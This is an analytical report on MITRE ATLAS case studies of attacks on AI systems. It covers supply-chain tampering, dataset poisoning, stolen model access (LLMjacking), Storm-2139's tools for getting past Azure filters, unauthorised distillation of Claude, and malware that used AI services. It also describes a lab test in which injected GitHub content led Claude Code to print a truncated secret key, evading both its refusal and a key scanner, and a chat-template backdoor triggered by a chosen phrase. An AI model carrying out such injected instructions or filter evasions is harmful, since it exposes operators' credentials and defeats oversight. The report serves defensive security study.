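The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 downloads in total. This fits Koi's weekly figure only if the package was available for little more than a week, which agrees with ThaiCERT's dates. Some of these downloads must have been of the harmless versions. Others may have come from automated systems that copy or scan new packages, or from one developer installing the package several times. The number of organisations that sent real email through version 1.0.16 could therefore be far below 300.

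The number of victims could be zero, although that seems unlikely. Koi and Postmark name no victim, and no outsider has seen the attacker's inbox. MITRE's statement that the attacker "successfully exfiltrated emails" is a reasonable inference from the code and the downloads. A stricter reader would call the effect on victims arguable, which would reduce the cases with both a clearly hostile actor and a clear effect from nine to eight.

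The developer gave no explanation when Koi contacted them, and deleted the package from npm. This prevented new downloads, but existing installations would continue to send blind copies of emails until users uninstalled the package.

### Exercises on the same routes

Researchers had tried similar methods before most of these incidents. PoisonGPT, from July 2023, was a language model that the company Mithril Security altered to give false information and uploaded to Hugging Face under the original's name with one letter missing. MITRE describes what users "could have" done with the model but doesn't report that anyone outside the project relied on it.

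A month later a researcher known as threlfall_hax registered accounts on Hugging Face in the names of real companies. Employees mistook the accounts for official ones and asked to join. Some uploaded private models, which the researcher could read and replace. This is better evidence than most exercises provide, because the people it fooled were not taking part in a test. The researcher also hid a remote-control program inside a model that continued to work normally, and named the program "training.bin" so it would look like part of the training process. In a separate demonstration, the researcher used a public editing tool to plant false facts in a version of Meta's Llama 2.

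In September, Trend Micro searched for exposed container registries and found more than 8,000, about 70% of which let outsiders change their contents as well as read them. The researchers downloaded over 20,000 software images and found 1,453 different models inside, including some for recognising faces and identity documents. They stopped there, but an attacker could have uploaded an altered image under the original name, and the owner's automated systems might then have installed it.

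| Exercise | Part that also appears in an incident | Part that does not |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonGPT | Borrowing a trusted name (Postmark); uploading a harmful model (Hugging Face) | A model edited to give false information |
| False organisations | Malware that runs when someone loads a model (Hugging Face) | Employees giving private models to an impostor |
| Exposed registries | Entry through AI systems left open to the internet (ShadowRay); unauthorised code in an official release (Amazon Q) | A stored model altered by an outsider |

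The right-hand column covers the models themselves, and the middle one mostly covers ordinary software. One likely reason is that a cryptocurrency miner starts earning money as soon as it runs, whereas a model that gives false answers makes money only if someone uses it for a decision the attacker can profit from.

Altered models would also be harder to find. ReversingLabs noticed the Hugging Face files because they could start programs and open network connections. A model that merely gave a wrong answer about one subject would do neither, so the lack of reported incidents is only modest evidence that nobody has tried.

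The same caution applies to poisoned training data. Many large datasets are lists of web addresses, and whoever controls an address can change its content. Researchers from Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and elsewhere found that enough addresses in ten popular datasets had expired for an attacker to buy them and poison the data. Altering 0.01% of the data could be enough for an attack. The researchers supplied no poisoned data, but they bought some of the addresses and logged requests to them, which showed that people were still downloading the datasets.

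In a 2025 exercise, Unit 42 found that when an author deletes a Hugging Face account, somebody else can register the name and upload a model at the old location. Software that still refers to that location may then download the replacement. Unit 42 used this to run its own code in Google's and Microsoft's cloud services for deploying models. The mistake resembles the one in the PyTorch case, where the installer accepted a package by name without checking who owned it.

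The other is the test in which Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research hid instructions in a model's template, which formats a conversation before the model reads it. The instructions took effect only when a chosen trigger appeared. The method worked on 18 models, and it leaves a model's learned weights unchanged, so checking them would not reveal it. ATLAS has no incident that uses either method.

### Attacks from 2026

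The July 2026 release of ATLAS includes no 2026 incident in which attackers gained access through AI software or its supply chain. Its closest cases from that year are exercises, such as the poisoned ClawdBot skill.

Microsoft's test of Claude Code on GitHub more closely resembles the Amazon Q attack, because it also targeted a credential in an automated software process. The researchers hid instructions in GitHub content and presented them as a compliance review. The agent read a secret key from its environment and printed it without the first few characters, which got past both the model's refusal and GitHub's scanner for exposed keys. The researchers knew the missing characters and could restore them. They ran the test in their own lab, so it doesn't show how many real projects had given the agent a valuable key.

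Real attacks from 2026 are easier to find outside the collection. Besides the intrusions through the LiteLLM gateway, attackers have exploited another flaw in Ray, CVE-2025-62593. On 17 August the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its list of vulnerabilities under active attack, according to Field Effect's *CISA flags actively exploited Ray vulnerability* (2026). Ray version 2.52.0 fixes the flaw.

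*U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw* (Paganini, 2026) explains that older versions of Ray tried to block commands from web browsers by checking whether a request's browser label began with "Mozilla". A browser can change that label, so a malicious web page could get a command past the check. This weakens Anyscale's original defence of the open Jobs API, which relied on a controlled network to keep strangers out, because a developer's browser may already be inside that network.

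At least one group of attackers got the method wrong. GajShield reports that the security company Bitsight examined an attempt by the RondoDox botnet and found that its requests began with "Mozilla". Ray was checking for that word, so the requests should have failed. CISA's listing is good evidence that attackers are using the flaw, but these reports do not identify a victim or give the number of successful attempts.

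## Stolen and abused access to hosted language models

The people who hijacked Ray servers wanted processors, mostly to mine cryptocurrency. In three other ATLAS incidents, the attackers wanted to use a language model and got access through stolen credentials or false accounts. In two more, malware used an AI service to help attack someone else.

All five cases involve hosted models, which run on a provider's computers and answer requests sent over the internet. Providers and security companies can log those requests. There is therefore fairly good evidence of what passed through an account, but weaker evidence of who sent the requests and what they did with the answers.

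### LLMjacking

A customer of a hosted model usually pays for the amount of text the model reads and writes, so anyone with the customer's credentials can run up the bill. The security company Sysdig named this practice LLMjacking. Brucato (2024), in *LLMjacking*, describes the attack its researchers observed:

1. The attackers broke into a system running an outdated version of Laravel, a framework for building web applications. The flaw they used dated from 2021.
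2. They found cloud credentials on the system and used them to enter the owner's cloud account.
3. They ran a script that could check credentials for ten AI services. On Amazon's service, Bedrock, they sent deliberately invalid requests, because the error message showed whether the account could use a model.
4. They looked up whether the owner was recording prompts and answers, which would have exposed what they were doing.
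5. They tried to use the models through a reverse proxy, a server that passes on many people's requests without revealing the credentials behind it.

Every step before the last is ordinary account theft. The proxy is the main evidence that the attackers meant to sell access, but it is indirect. The checking script referred to a known proxy program, and some requests to the models carried that program's label. Brucato also shows a working proxy, but says that nothing ties it to this attack and mentions another possible motive, extracting data to train a model. MITRE states more firmly that the attackers created a proxy to supply cybercriminals with access. That is a reasonable reading of the traces, but Sysdig did not report seeing a sale.

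The first victim's identity is also unclear. Brucato refers to the logging "in our setup", so the account may have been a decoy that Sysdig ran to attract attackers. If so, the original report shows what thieves were trying to do, and only later reports show that anyone lost money.

### The estimate of $46,000 a day

The best-known number in the case is Sysdig's estimate of the worst-case cost to a victim, and Brucato gives the full calculation. Providers measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The example uses Anthropic's Claude 2, which cost $0.008 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.024 per 1,000 output tokens. Amazon let a customer process up to 500,000 tokens a minute in each region.

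At the average of the two prices, $0.016, a thief using the full allowance would run up charges of $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day in one region and $46,080 a day in four.

The estimate assumes that the thief never pauses and that half the tokens are output. With the same allowance, the bill would be close to $23,000 if almost all the tokens were input and $69,000 if almost all were output. Long chats tend towards the lower figure because the user's software normally resends the whole conversation with each new message. The $46,000 is therefore a fair guide to what a thief could spend, but it doesn't describe what any victim paid.

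Real use was much less steady. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) reports that the company detected more than 85,000 requests to Bedrock over several months. Of these, 61,000 came within three hours on 11 July 2024 and another 15,000 on 24 July. Most days had only hundreds. A monthly average would hide these bursts, and a victim who checked the bill once a month would notice them too late.

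Sysdig raised its worst-case estimate to over $100,000 a day for Claude 3 Opus, a newer and more expensive model. On 2 November 2026, Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) described cases handled by Mandiant, its incident response business. David's *LLMjacking* (2026) relays Google's figures that some victims received more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and some lost as much as $1 million before the access ended.

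TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* says in its subheading that a business can run up $100,000 "in minutes", much faster than David's daily figure. The daily figure is safer to use, but even that probably describes unusually bad cases, since a company with a small unexplained charge has little reason to call in Mandiant.

### What people did with the stolen access

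MITRE warns that cybercriminals could use stolen access to the models for malicious purposes. Most of the prompts Sysdig recorded in 2024 were for entertainment. About 95% involved role-playing, in which the user talks to the model as if it were a character, and most of these conversations were sexual. About 80% of the prompts were in English and 10% in Korean.

Other users wanted help with a picture puzzle or with extracting text from images. One was apparently a student at a Russian university, working on a chatbot that would give students their timetables and grades. Sysdig thinks this person used stolen access because Western companies had restricted their services in Russia.

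These prompts come from people who didn't check whether anyone was recording them, so the sample would miss more careful users, including professional criminals. But the figures show that a market for stolen access can exist without much demand from hackers. People whom a provider has banned, or who live where it doesn't operate, also have a reason to pay.

At first, the thieves used models that the account owner had already switched on, and avoided accounts that recorded prompts. Within months, Sysdig saw them switching on new models themselves and deleting the recording settings. One attacker had a model write a script that sent the model requests continuously and started again whenever it refused. As well as stealing access, this attacker was trying to wear down the model's safeguards.

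### Resale in 2026

Google's report provides better evidence of resale than the first LLMjacking case did. According to David, a service called Jet Night offered unlimited use of AI models for about $60 a month, and Google believes it ran on stolen API keys, the codes that identify paying customers. Intruders in the ShadowRay attacks could reach keys of this kind for OpenAI accounts. Jet Night's low price supports Google's suspicion, because heavy users could easily cost an honest reseller more than $60 a month. The price doesn't prove that the keys were stolen, since a reseller could also be abusing free trials or exaggerating what "unlimited" means.

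Hackers now appear to be among the customers for stolen model access. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the security company Bitsight's finding that an autonomous hacking tool on sale in criminal forums ran on stolen keys. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said attacks had become cheaper because hacking software was widely available, along with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

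An attacker who can run a capable open model doesn't need a stolen key, so shutting down the resellers would hinder some attackers without stopping them. Neither account gives the share of attacks that relied on stolen access.

MITRE's case study covers none of this. According to a note in the record dated April 2025, the attacks were continuing and changing, but the case study is limited to Sysdig's initial report. The collection therefore has one entry for more than two years of thefts from an unknown number of victims.

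### Storm-2139

Storm-2139 is the name Microsoft gave to a network that sold access to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which businesses use to access OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members collected customers' credentials exposed in public sources and used them to enter the customers' accounts. The network also ran a reverse proxy. Both methods resemble LLMjacking, but Storm-2139 also supplied tools for getting past the service's safeguards.

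MITRE divides the people involved into creators, who developed the tools, providers, who modified and supplied them, and users, who generated the content, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. MITRE reports that when the filters blocked a request, people reworded it until a version got through.

As in the Shanghai face-check fraud, specialists sold a way past a safeguard to people with other aims. The users therefore needed no technical skill, and removing a few of them would have had little effect, so the developers were a more useful target for Microsoft.

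Customers whose credentials the network used faced charges to their accounts or misuse of them, and the people shown in the images suffered a more personal harm. Microsoft was also a victim, but it investigated the network, sued, and supplied nearly all the public evidence.

#### The civil case

Microsoft filed its complaint under seal in December 2024, and the court made it public the next month, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*. ATLAS also dates the incident to December 2024, but the activity must have begun before Microsoft filed the complaint.

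On 10 January 2025, Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) reported that a federal judge in Virginia had authorised Microsoft to seize a website it called instrumental to the scheme. In February the company named four alleged developers in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* lists them as defendants alongside seven unidentified people.

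The seizure is the clearest result of the case, but a judge can authorise one at an early stage without deciding whether the defendants are liable. There doesn't seem to have been a widely reported final judgment, so the account of who did what remains Microsoft's allegation, which is weaker than the evidence in the Shanghai and California frauds, which ended in convictions.

There is less reason to doubt that the abuse happened, because Microsoft could see its customers' accounts and the requests made through them, and it had little to gain from announcing that strangers had bypassed its safeguards. It said it wanted to dismantle the operation and deter others. A civil judgment might not achieve much against developers in four jurisdictions, but losing their website and anonymity would make the service harder to run.

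### The distillation of Claude

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges.

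| Company | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic | Main grounds for attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid censored topics | Request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of tools, coding, data analysis, vision | Request data that matched senior staff's public profiles |
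| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools | Request data, infrastructure and timing that matched its public product plans |

MiniMax accounts for almost four fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1%, so the label "industrial-scale" fits MiniMax much better than DeepSeek.

The companies sent Claude large numbers of prompts about the abilities they wanted and trained on the replies, the same basic method the Berkeley researchers used to imitate translation services in 2020. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against criteria, so that the grades could guide another model's training, and write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. A single prompt of this kind looks harmless, but Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns because near-identical prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from coordinated accounts.

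Anthropic's evidence is most persuasive for MiniMax, which the company caught while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Independent customers might also try a new model quickly, but they would be unlikely to send it the same narrow set of tasks.

Anthropic describes the types of evidence it holds without publishing the data, so outsiders can't check the attribution. It says that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their own services, but it doesn't name those companies. None of the three accused companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

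The total of 24,000 accounts may overstate how many the three companies set up for themselves. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so the companies went through services that resell access. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. If the 24,000 include these accounts, many may have belonged to a reseller that also served other customers.

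#### How MITRE retells it

MITRE's record is based entirely on Anthropic's report and is sometimes worded less cautiously. It states that the distilled models lack safeguards and that the companies acquired Claude's capabilities. Anthropic also says the models lack safeguards, but then explains only that such models are "unlikely" to retain them. Anthropic doesn't report tests of the finished models, and nobody has published a measurement of how much training on Claude's outputs improved them.

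MITRE also writes that distillation undermined "Anthropic's export controls", but the controls are the US government's. Anthropic supports them, and argues in the same report that its findings strengthen the case for restricting China's access to advanced chips. The company therefore had a political as well as a commercial interest in the accusation, which is a reason to treat the wider claims about China's progress more cautiously than the counts of requests.

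#### An attack or a breach of terms?

Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. It also wrote that Anthropic had accused the three companies of violating corporate law. Anthropic makes the narrower allegation that they broke its terms of service and regional restrictions, and it calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method".

The case against calling this an attack is fairly strong. Nobody broke into Anthropic's systems or made Claude malfunction. Claude answered questions, as it is meant to, and somebody presumably paid for many of the answers. If a company in a permitted country had used an account in its own name and then trained a rival model on the answers, most people would call it a breach of contract.

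But Anthropic also accuses the three companies of using false accounts to get a service it had refused to sell them, and of spreading out their requests to avoid notice. By its account, they also took something valuable, since copying a model's abilities saves much of the cost of developing them. That is enough to count them as hostile. The case should stay in the collection because of the deception, but that doesn't mean every use of distillation belongs there.

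### SesameOp: an AI service as a letterbox

In July 2025 Microsoft's incident response team was investigating an intrusion when it found a new backdoor, a program that gives an intruder continuing access to a system. Microsoft (2025) named the backdoor SesameOp. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Assistants API Exploited in 'SesameOp' Backdoor*, the intruders had been in the victim's network for several months. They had tampered with Microsoft's Visual Studio programming tools to help them run commands.

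The SesameOp malware received its instructions through OpenAI's Assistants API, which developers used to build assistants and store messages for them. The operator left encrypted commands there. The malware retrieved them, ran them on the victim's system and sent back encrypted results through the API, then deleted the messages.

Connecting to OpenAI helped the intruders hide their traffic. A connection to an unknown server can alert a security team, but many companies have staff and software that contact OpenAI all day.

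Microsoft describes the API's role in SesameOp as storage or relay. That role did not require a language model to read the commands or write a reply, so many other online services that store messages could have done the same job. SesameOp is a good example of intruders hiding in ordinary business traffic, but it shows almost nothing about the weaknesses of AI.

Check Point's 2026 exercise with Grok and Microsoft Copilot is a more instructive version of the idea. The malware prompted a public assistant to fetch and summarise a web page that contained the researchers' commands. The method relied on the assistant's ability to browse and summarise, and it needed no account or key that the provider could cancel. ATLAS lists no incident in which criminals used it.

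### LAMEHUG: malware that asked a model for commands

The LAMEHUG malware made more use of a model. Ukrainian authorities reported it in July 2025 and attributed it to APT28, a Russian state-backed hacking group. MITRE describes an attack on Ukraine's security and defence sector that began when the group sent emails from a government account it had taken over, posing as a ministry representative. The malware was in an attachment called "Appendix.pdf.zip".

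On an infected computer, LAMEHUG used Hugging Face to send written task descriptions to Qwen 2.5 Coder, a Chinese model for programming. The model replied with commands that gathered information about the computer and searched the user's documents, desktop and downloads folders for files to send out.

A competent programmer could have written the same commands directly into the malware. MITRE suggests that generating them during the attack may make the malware harder to detect. This is plausible, because a scanner that looks for known commands wouldn't find them in the file. But the malware then depended on reaching Hugging Face and getting a usable answer, and its requests could expose it. APT28 may have been experimenting as much as looking for an advantage.

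The record is inconsistent about whether the malware sent out any files. MITRE writes in the description that it "was configured to" collect and send them, but writes in the last step that it did send them. MITRE names no organisation that lost files, so the effect on victims is unclear. One of the record's eight steps involves a model, and the other seven could appear in almost any espionage campaign that starts with an email.

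### Was the AI the tool or the target?

MITRE's choice of targets in these five records shows how unsettled the question is.

| Case | Target listed by MITRE | What the attackers used the AI service for | Who bore most of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMjacking | Cloud-based language model services | Free use of models, probably for resale | Account owners |
| Storm-2139 | Microsoft Azure OpenAI Service | Images that the service prohibits | Account owners and the people depicted |
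| Distillation | Anthropic Claude | Training rival models | Anthropic |
| SesameOp | OpenAI Assistants API | Passing on commands | The organisation under attack |
| LAMEHUG | Ukraine's security and defence sector | Writing commands | The organisations under attack |

SesameOp and LAMEHUG both used AI services to attack someone else, but MITRE lists the service as the target of SesameOp and the human victims as the target of LAMEHUG. SesameOp's entry is less accurate, because the intruders misused OpenAI's service to spy on the organisation whose network they had entered.

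A useful test for including a case in a collection of attacks on AI systems is whether the attack would have been impossible without AI. LLMjacking, the Storm-2139 case and the distillation of Claude meet this test, because without language models there would have been no access to steal, no safeguards to bypass and no model to distil. SesameOp and LAMEHUG don't meet it, because SesameOp's operators could have used another online service and LAMEHUG could have had its commands built in, as malware usually does.

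MITRE's own definitions support the same conclusion. MITRE files SesameOp's only step under Command and Control, which ATLAS defines as communicating with "compromised AI systems", but the compromised system was an organisation's ordinary network. It files LAMEHUG's use of Qwen under AI Attack Staging, whose techniques prepare an attack on a target model, but LAMEHUG had no target model.

Keeping both cases in ATLAS could help defenders. The company that runs an AI service is well placed to notice and stop this kind of abuse, and it is more likely to look for examples in ATLAS than in a general catalogue of intrusions. Security teams also need to know that traffic to a familiar AI provider can be malicious.

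That is a good reason to publish the cases, but they fit better in ATT&CK now that it includes AI-focused techniques. Its users defend ordinary networks, where both attacks did their damage. If ATLAS included every case of AI used as a tool, those cases would also far outnumber the rest, judging by the 832 accounts Anthropic banned.

If MITRE wants to keep such cases in ATLAS, a separate label would prevent most of the confusion. Readers could then exclude SesameOp and LAMEHUG from a count of attacks on AI systems. That would reduce the number of incidents from 18 to 16, those with a clearly hostile actor from 13 to 11, and those that also had a clear effect on a victim from nine to eight. Neither case is among the five in which the attacker targeted a model, so that count would not change.

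## How attackers in incidents differ from researchers in exercises

The biggest difference between attackers and researchers in ATLAS is in their use of prompt injection. Researchers used it in 28 of the 50 exercises, while attackers tried it in two of the 18 incidents and failed both times. Attackers also caused financial losses, which the exercises describe only as possible. When attackers tried to fool a model, they seldom used the specially crafted inputs that researchers favour. Most of the other differences in the raw counts shrink or disappear when examined closely.

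### Seven techniques compared

The table is based on the steps that MITRE ATLAS lists for each case. A case counts once for each technique, even if several steps use it, and variants count under the main technique. "Crafted adversarial data" means inputs altered so that a model gives the wrong output, and "unsecured credentials" are passwords or keys left where an intruder can find them.

| Technique | Incidents (of 18) | Exercises (of 50) |
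|---|---|---|
| Proxy model | 0 (0%) | 6 (12%) |
| Crafted adversarial data | 2 (11%) | 11 (22%) |
| Model evasion | 5 (28%) | 13 (26%) |
| Unsecured credentials | 4 (22%) | 3 (6%) |
| Supply chain compromise | 7 (39%) | 11 (22%) |
| Prompt injection | 2 (11%) | 28 (56%) |
| Financial harm | 6 (33%) | 5 (10%) |

These counts include steps that MITRE describes only as possible, as in all five exercises under financial harm. For example, Zenity planted false bank details in Copilot, which would have cost money only if somebody had made the transfer. The incidents include actual losses, such as the $3.4 million that California paid out and the computing power that intruders took from owners of Ray servers.

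The difference in supply chain compromise is probably not real. Three of the seven incidents fit the heading poorly. In the Tay and VirusTotal cases, people fed unwanted data to a system that accepted it from anyone, and in ShadowRay nobody observed the step in question, the replacement of models. Without those three, the share of incidents with a supply chain compromise falls to 22%, the same as for exercises. At least five of the eleven exercises also fit poorly, because the compromise they describe is hypothetical.

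The difference in credentials comes from how MITRE classifies their theft, with separate techniques for keys taken from a chat assistant's documents, an agent's settings, a program's memory or a browser. The shares are similar when all cases with a step under the tactic Credential Access are counted, at four incidents (22%) and ten exercises (20%). The LLMjacking thieves and the Amazon Q intruder used credentials to get in, but in exercises such as those on Slack AI and Claude Code, stealing credentials was the goal.

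Model evasion appears in almost the same share of incidents and exercises, but the methods differed. Researchers crafted adversarial data in 11 of their 13 evasion cases. In eight of those, MITRE classifies the method as optimising the input or preparing it on a copy of the model. MITRE lists a step for crafted data in only one of the five evasion incidents, the phishing pages with altered logos, and classifies it as manual editing. The other four incidents involved an animated photo, forged licences, a deepfake tool and a message in plain English.

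### How the date affects the comparison

Researchers' interests changed sharply once chatbots became popular, so the comparison needs to take account of when each case happened.

| Technique | Incidents before 2023 (of 7) | Exercises before 2023 (of 12) | Incidents from 2023 (of 11) | Exercises from 2023 (of 38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy model | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Crafted adversarial data | 2 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
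| Model evasion | 3 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Prompt injection | 0 | 0 | 2 | 28 |

All six exercises with proxy models date from 2019 to 2021, and no later exercise in the collection uses one. Using proxy models is therefore more a feature of early research than a difference between researchers and attackers. Their absence from the incidents could also be due to chance, since a random draw of 18 of the 68 cases would include no case with a proxy model about 15% of the time.

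The three companies that distilled Claude also copied a model from its answers, but they wanted a product, not a proxy model for preparing an attack on the original. MITRE classifies the case as extracting a model, a technique it doesn't use for any of the other 67 cases.

Crafted adversarial data has almost disappeared as well. The only related exercise since 2023 is by the security company Skyld, which recovered the models inside Google's Photos app for Android. Some were encrypted, so the researchers intercepted them after the app decrypted them. MITRE writes that an attacker "could" use the models to craft misleading inputs, but doesn't describe anyone doing so.

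Prompt injection is still more common in exercises than in incidents when only cases since 2023 are counted, appearing in 74% of exercises and 18% of incidents. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 random draws of 18 cases from the whole collection would include two or fewer with prompt injection. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gap, though the way cases reach ATLAS could still account for much of it. Criminals also manipulate models with words in other ways. For example, Storm-2139's customers reworded blocked requests until they got past the filters, which MITRE classifies as a jailbreak.

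### A copied filter and a blurred logo

The attack on Proofpoint's email filter and the altered phishing pages had similar aims, but required very different amounts of work.

Pearce and Landers had to collect scores, train a copy of the model and search it for influential words before they could write their malicious emails, whereas a phisher who blurred a logo needed only an image editor and a few minutes.

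The researchers gained more from their work than the phisher did. They had a list of words that they could reuse in any number of emails, and they could see their scores improve. The phisher had one altered page and probably could not tell whether a model had misclassified it, or even whether a model was involved.

The two attacks also call for different defences. MITRE ATLAS recommends defending against proxy models by giving less precise outputs and limiting the number of queries. These measures would have hindered Pearce and Landers but not a phisher who never queried the model.

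### What outsiders can see of an attack

Exercises in MITRE's file average about nine steps, and incidents average six. Researchers can describe everything they did, while investigators have to work backwards from what they find, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that real attacks are simpler.

Reconnaissance appears in 23 of the 50 exercises (46%) but in only three incidents (17%). Attackers also have to choose and study their targets, but they can do much of this by reading public documents or scanning the internet, which a victim has little chance of noticing. Even in ShadowRay, one of the three incidents, MITRE says that attackers "can" scan for exposed servers but doesn't describe a scan that anyone traced.

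SesameOp's record has a single step, the use of OpenAI's service to pass on commands. MITRE included only the part of the attack that involved AI, so the record leaves out how the intruders got into the network and stayed there for months.

A step missing from a case study is weaker evidence that the step didn't happen if the case is an incident than if it is an exercise. An attacker who trained a proxy model on a private computer would leave no direct trace of it. The victim might see an unusual number of queries, or only a malicious file that the detector missed.

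### Do attackers use the cheapest method that works?

The phishing study found that simple tricks were enough to confuse a commercial detector, and several other incidents appear to have required little money or effort. The Shanghai group paid 30 yuan for a set of portraits and personal details. The Postmark impostor added one line of code, and the intruders on Ray servers used an interface that required no password.

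Attackers also seem more willing to use other people's tools. MITRE's technique for obtaining a ready-made tool appears in four incidents (22%) and three exercises (6%). The VirusTotal uploader used a public program to alter the ransomware, and the LLMjacking thieves used a public key checker and proxy. The technique for developing a tool appears in three incidents (17%) and 12 exercises (24%). These figures are consistent with attackers preferring to save effort, but the numbers are small and the records are incomplete. For example, MITRE doesn't list the development of SesameOp or LAMEHUG, which somebody must have written.

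LAMEHUG is the clearest counter-example to the idea that attackers choose the simplest method, because building the commands into the malware would have been simpler than getting them from a language model. If APT28 was experimenting, it wasn't looking for the simplest method.

The distillation of Claude involved more than 16 million exchanges, but it may still have cost much less than developing the same abilities independently. Despite its size, it could support the claim that attackers choose the cheapest option that works. That claim is hard to test, because almost any attack can look like the cheapest option if one assumes that the attacker considered the alternatives and rejected them as too expensive or unlikely to work.

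The ATLAS case studies can't settle this question because they seldom give costs and almost never describe what else an attacker tried. They better support the weaker claim that attackers often use simple or familiar methods when those are good enough.

### Do they enter through ordinary security failures?

An ordinary security failure is a weakness that would matter just as much in a system without AI, such as an unpatched program, an exposed key or a hacked email account. Some incidents are hard to classify, but the following grouping is reasonable.

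| Way in | Number | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary security failure | 8 | Clearview AI, PyTorch, ShadowRay, LLMjacking, LAMEHUG, Amazon Q, Postmark, Storm-2139 |
| Service open to the public or to account holders | 4 | VirusTotal, Tay, Hugging Face models, distillation of Claude |
| False identity | 3 | Shanghai, ID.me, ProKYC |
| Unknown, or no intrusion described | 3 | Phishing pages, SesameOp, Skynet |

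Ordinary failures were the most common way in, but they account for only seven of 17 incidents. These counts leave out Clearview AI, where the intruders were researchers.

In the four cases involving an open service, the attackers used the service roughly as other customers did. They did not have to break in, so a firewall or a software update would not have stopped any of these attacks.

The three identity frauds are the only cases in which attackers had to pass a check involving AI to get in. The Shanghai and ID.me cases were partly failures of the procedure around the model, so they could also reasonably go in the first row, which would raise its count from seven to nine.

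Of the 30 exercises against products built on language models, only three relied on ordinary weaknesses in the surrounding software. This reflects what the researchers were looking for, since a company that studies prompt injection will report prompt injection. Security companies reported eight of the 18 incidents, and a company that investigates hacked servers will find open interfaces and stolen keys. Some of the apparent difference in behaviour between attackers and researchers may therefore come from who reported the cases.

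### Do they seek money or access?

Attackers clearly or very probably wanted money in seven incidents: the Shanghai and California frauds, ShadowRay, LLMjacking, the phishing pages, ProKYC and Storm-2139. MITRE lists all of these except the phishing pages under financial harm. That heading describes the damage to the victim, who can lose money even when the attacker wants something else.

The motives in the other incidents are more varied. APT28's use of LAMEHUG against Ukraine's security and defence sector suggests espionage, as does SesameOp's long presence in a network. The companies accused of distilling Claude wanted its abilities, which have commercial value. Nobody has established why the Postmark impostor collected other people's emails.

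Tay is the clearest counter-example. Its attackers gained neither money nor useful access, and apparently wanted to make a Microsoft product say offensive things. The Amazon Q intruder claimed to want to expose poor security, and spiderSilk's researchers exposed Clearview's poor security. The motive is unknown or disputed in four more cases: VirusTotal, PyTorch, the Hugging Face models and Skynet.

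"Money or access" is also too broad to be a useful prediction. Intruders need access for almost any aim, including espionage, theft and sabotage, so the claim is hard to refute. The narrower claim that attackers mostly want money holds for seven of the 17 incidents that may have involved a real adversary. It might also hold for some of the incidents whose motives are unknown.

The groups are so small that each incident accounts for almost six percentage points and each exercise for two. The cases also aren't independent, since a few researchers supplied several of the exercises. The random draws described earlier allow for the size of the groups but not for how cases entered the collection.

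### Raff and colleagues' review of ATLAS cases

The most relevant outside study is *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023). It is about whether companies should make their models robust, meaning hard to fool with crafted inputs, or protect them by other means.

Most of the paper's examples come from ATLAS. It leaves out cases that lack a detailed outside reference or relied only on human effort, and includes well-known attacks from elsewhere. Five of its eight cases are in ATLAS: Cylance, the translation services, Clearview AI, Proofpoint and the Shanghai fraud. The other three are a printed patch worn on a hat to defeat face recognition, a sound that fooled a voice check, and Google's accusation that Bing had copied its search results.

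For each case, they asked whether the attacker had an easier alternative, whether the attack would achieve a realistic goal, whether defences outside machine learning would have helped, and whether anyone had acted with malice. Only the Shanghai fraud and the Bing accusation involved an actor other than researchers, and the Bing case was a dispute between competitors.

Raff and colleagues considered robust models essential in only one case, Cylance, because customers could take the product apart and study it. They thought robustness should also be part of the response to the Clearview leak. In the other cases, they preferred measures such as extra identity checks or saw no need for any change. For the Shanghai platform, they suggested fingerprints or, better, registering people in person and giving each person a cryptographic key.

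#### When a robust model is worth its cost

The study supports its advice with a simple calculation. Suppose a model is right a fraction *A* of the time, a fraction *p* of its inputs are attacks, and making it robust lowers its accuracy by *z*. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, that the robust model handles attacks as well as any other input, and that all errors cost the same. The robust model is then worth having only if

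*z* < *A* × *p*

If the standard model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model would need to be at least 94.05% accurate, which is a loss of no more than 0.95 percentage points.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that all errors do equal harm. If an error caused by an attacker does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the same reasoning allows a loss of about 8.7 points. A bank facing fraud could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from a company that sorts holiday photos. The calculation also leaves out training, which according to the paper can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing for a robust model.

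ATLAS can't supply the value of *p*, because it doesn't count harmless inputs or unreported attacks. The paper recommends that companies estimate *p* by having people carefully check a random sample of the model's decisions.

#### Agreement and disagreement with the incidents

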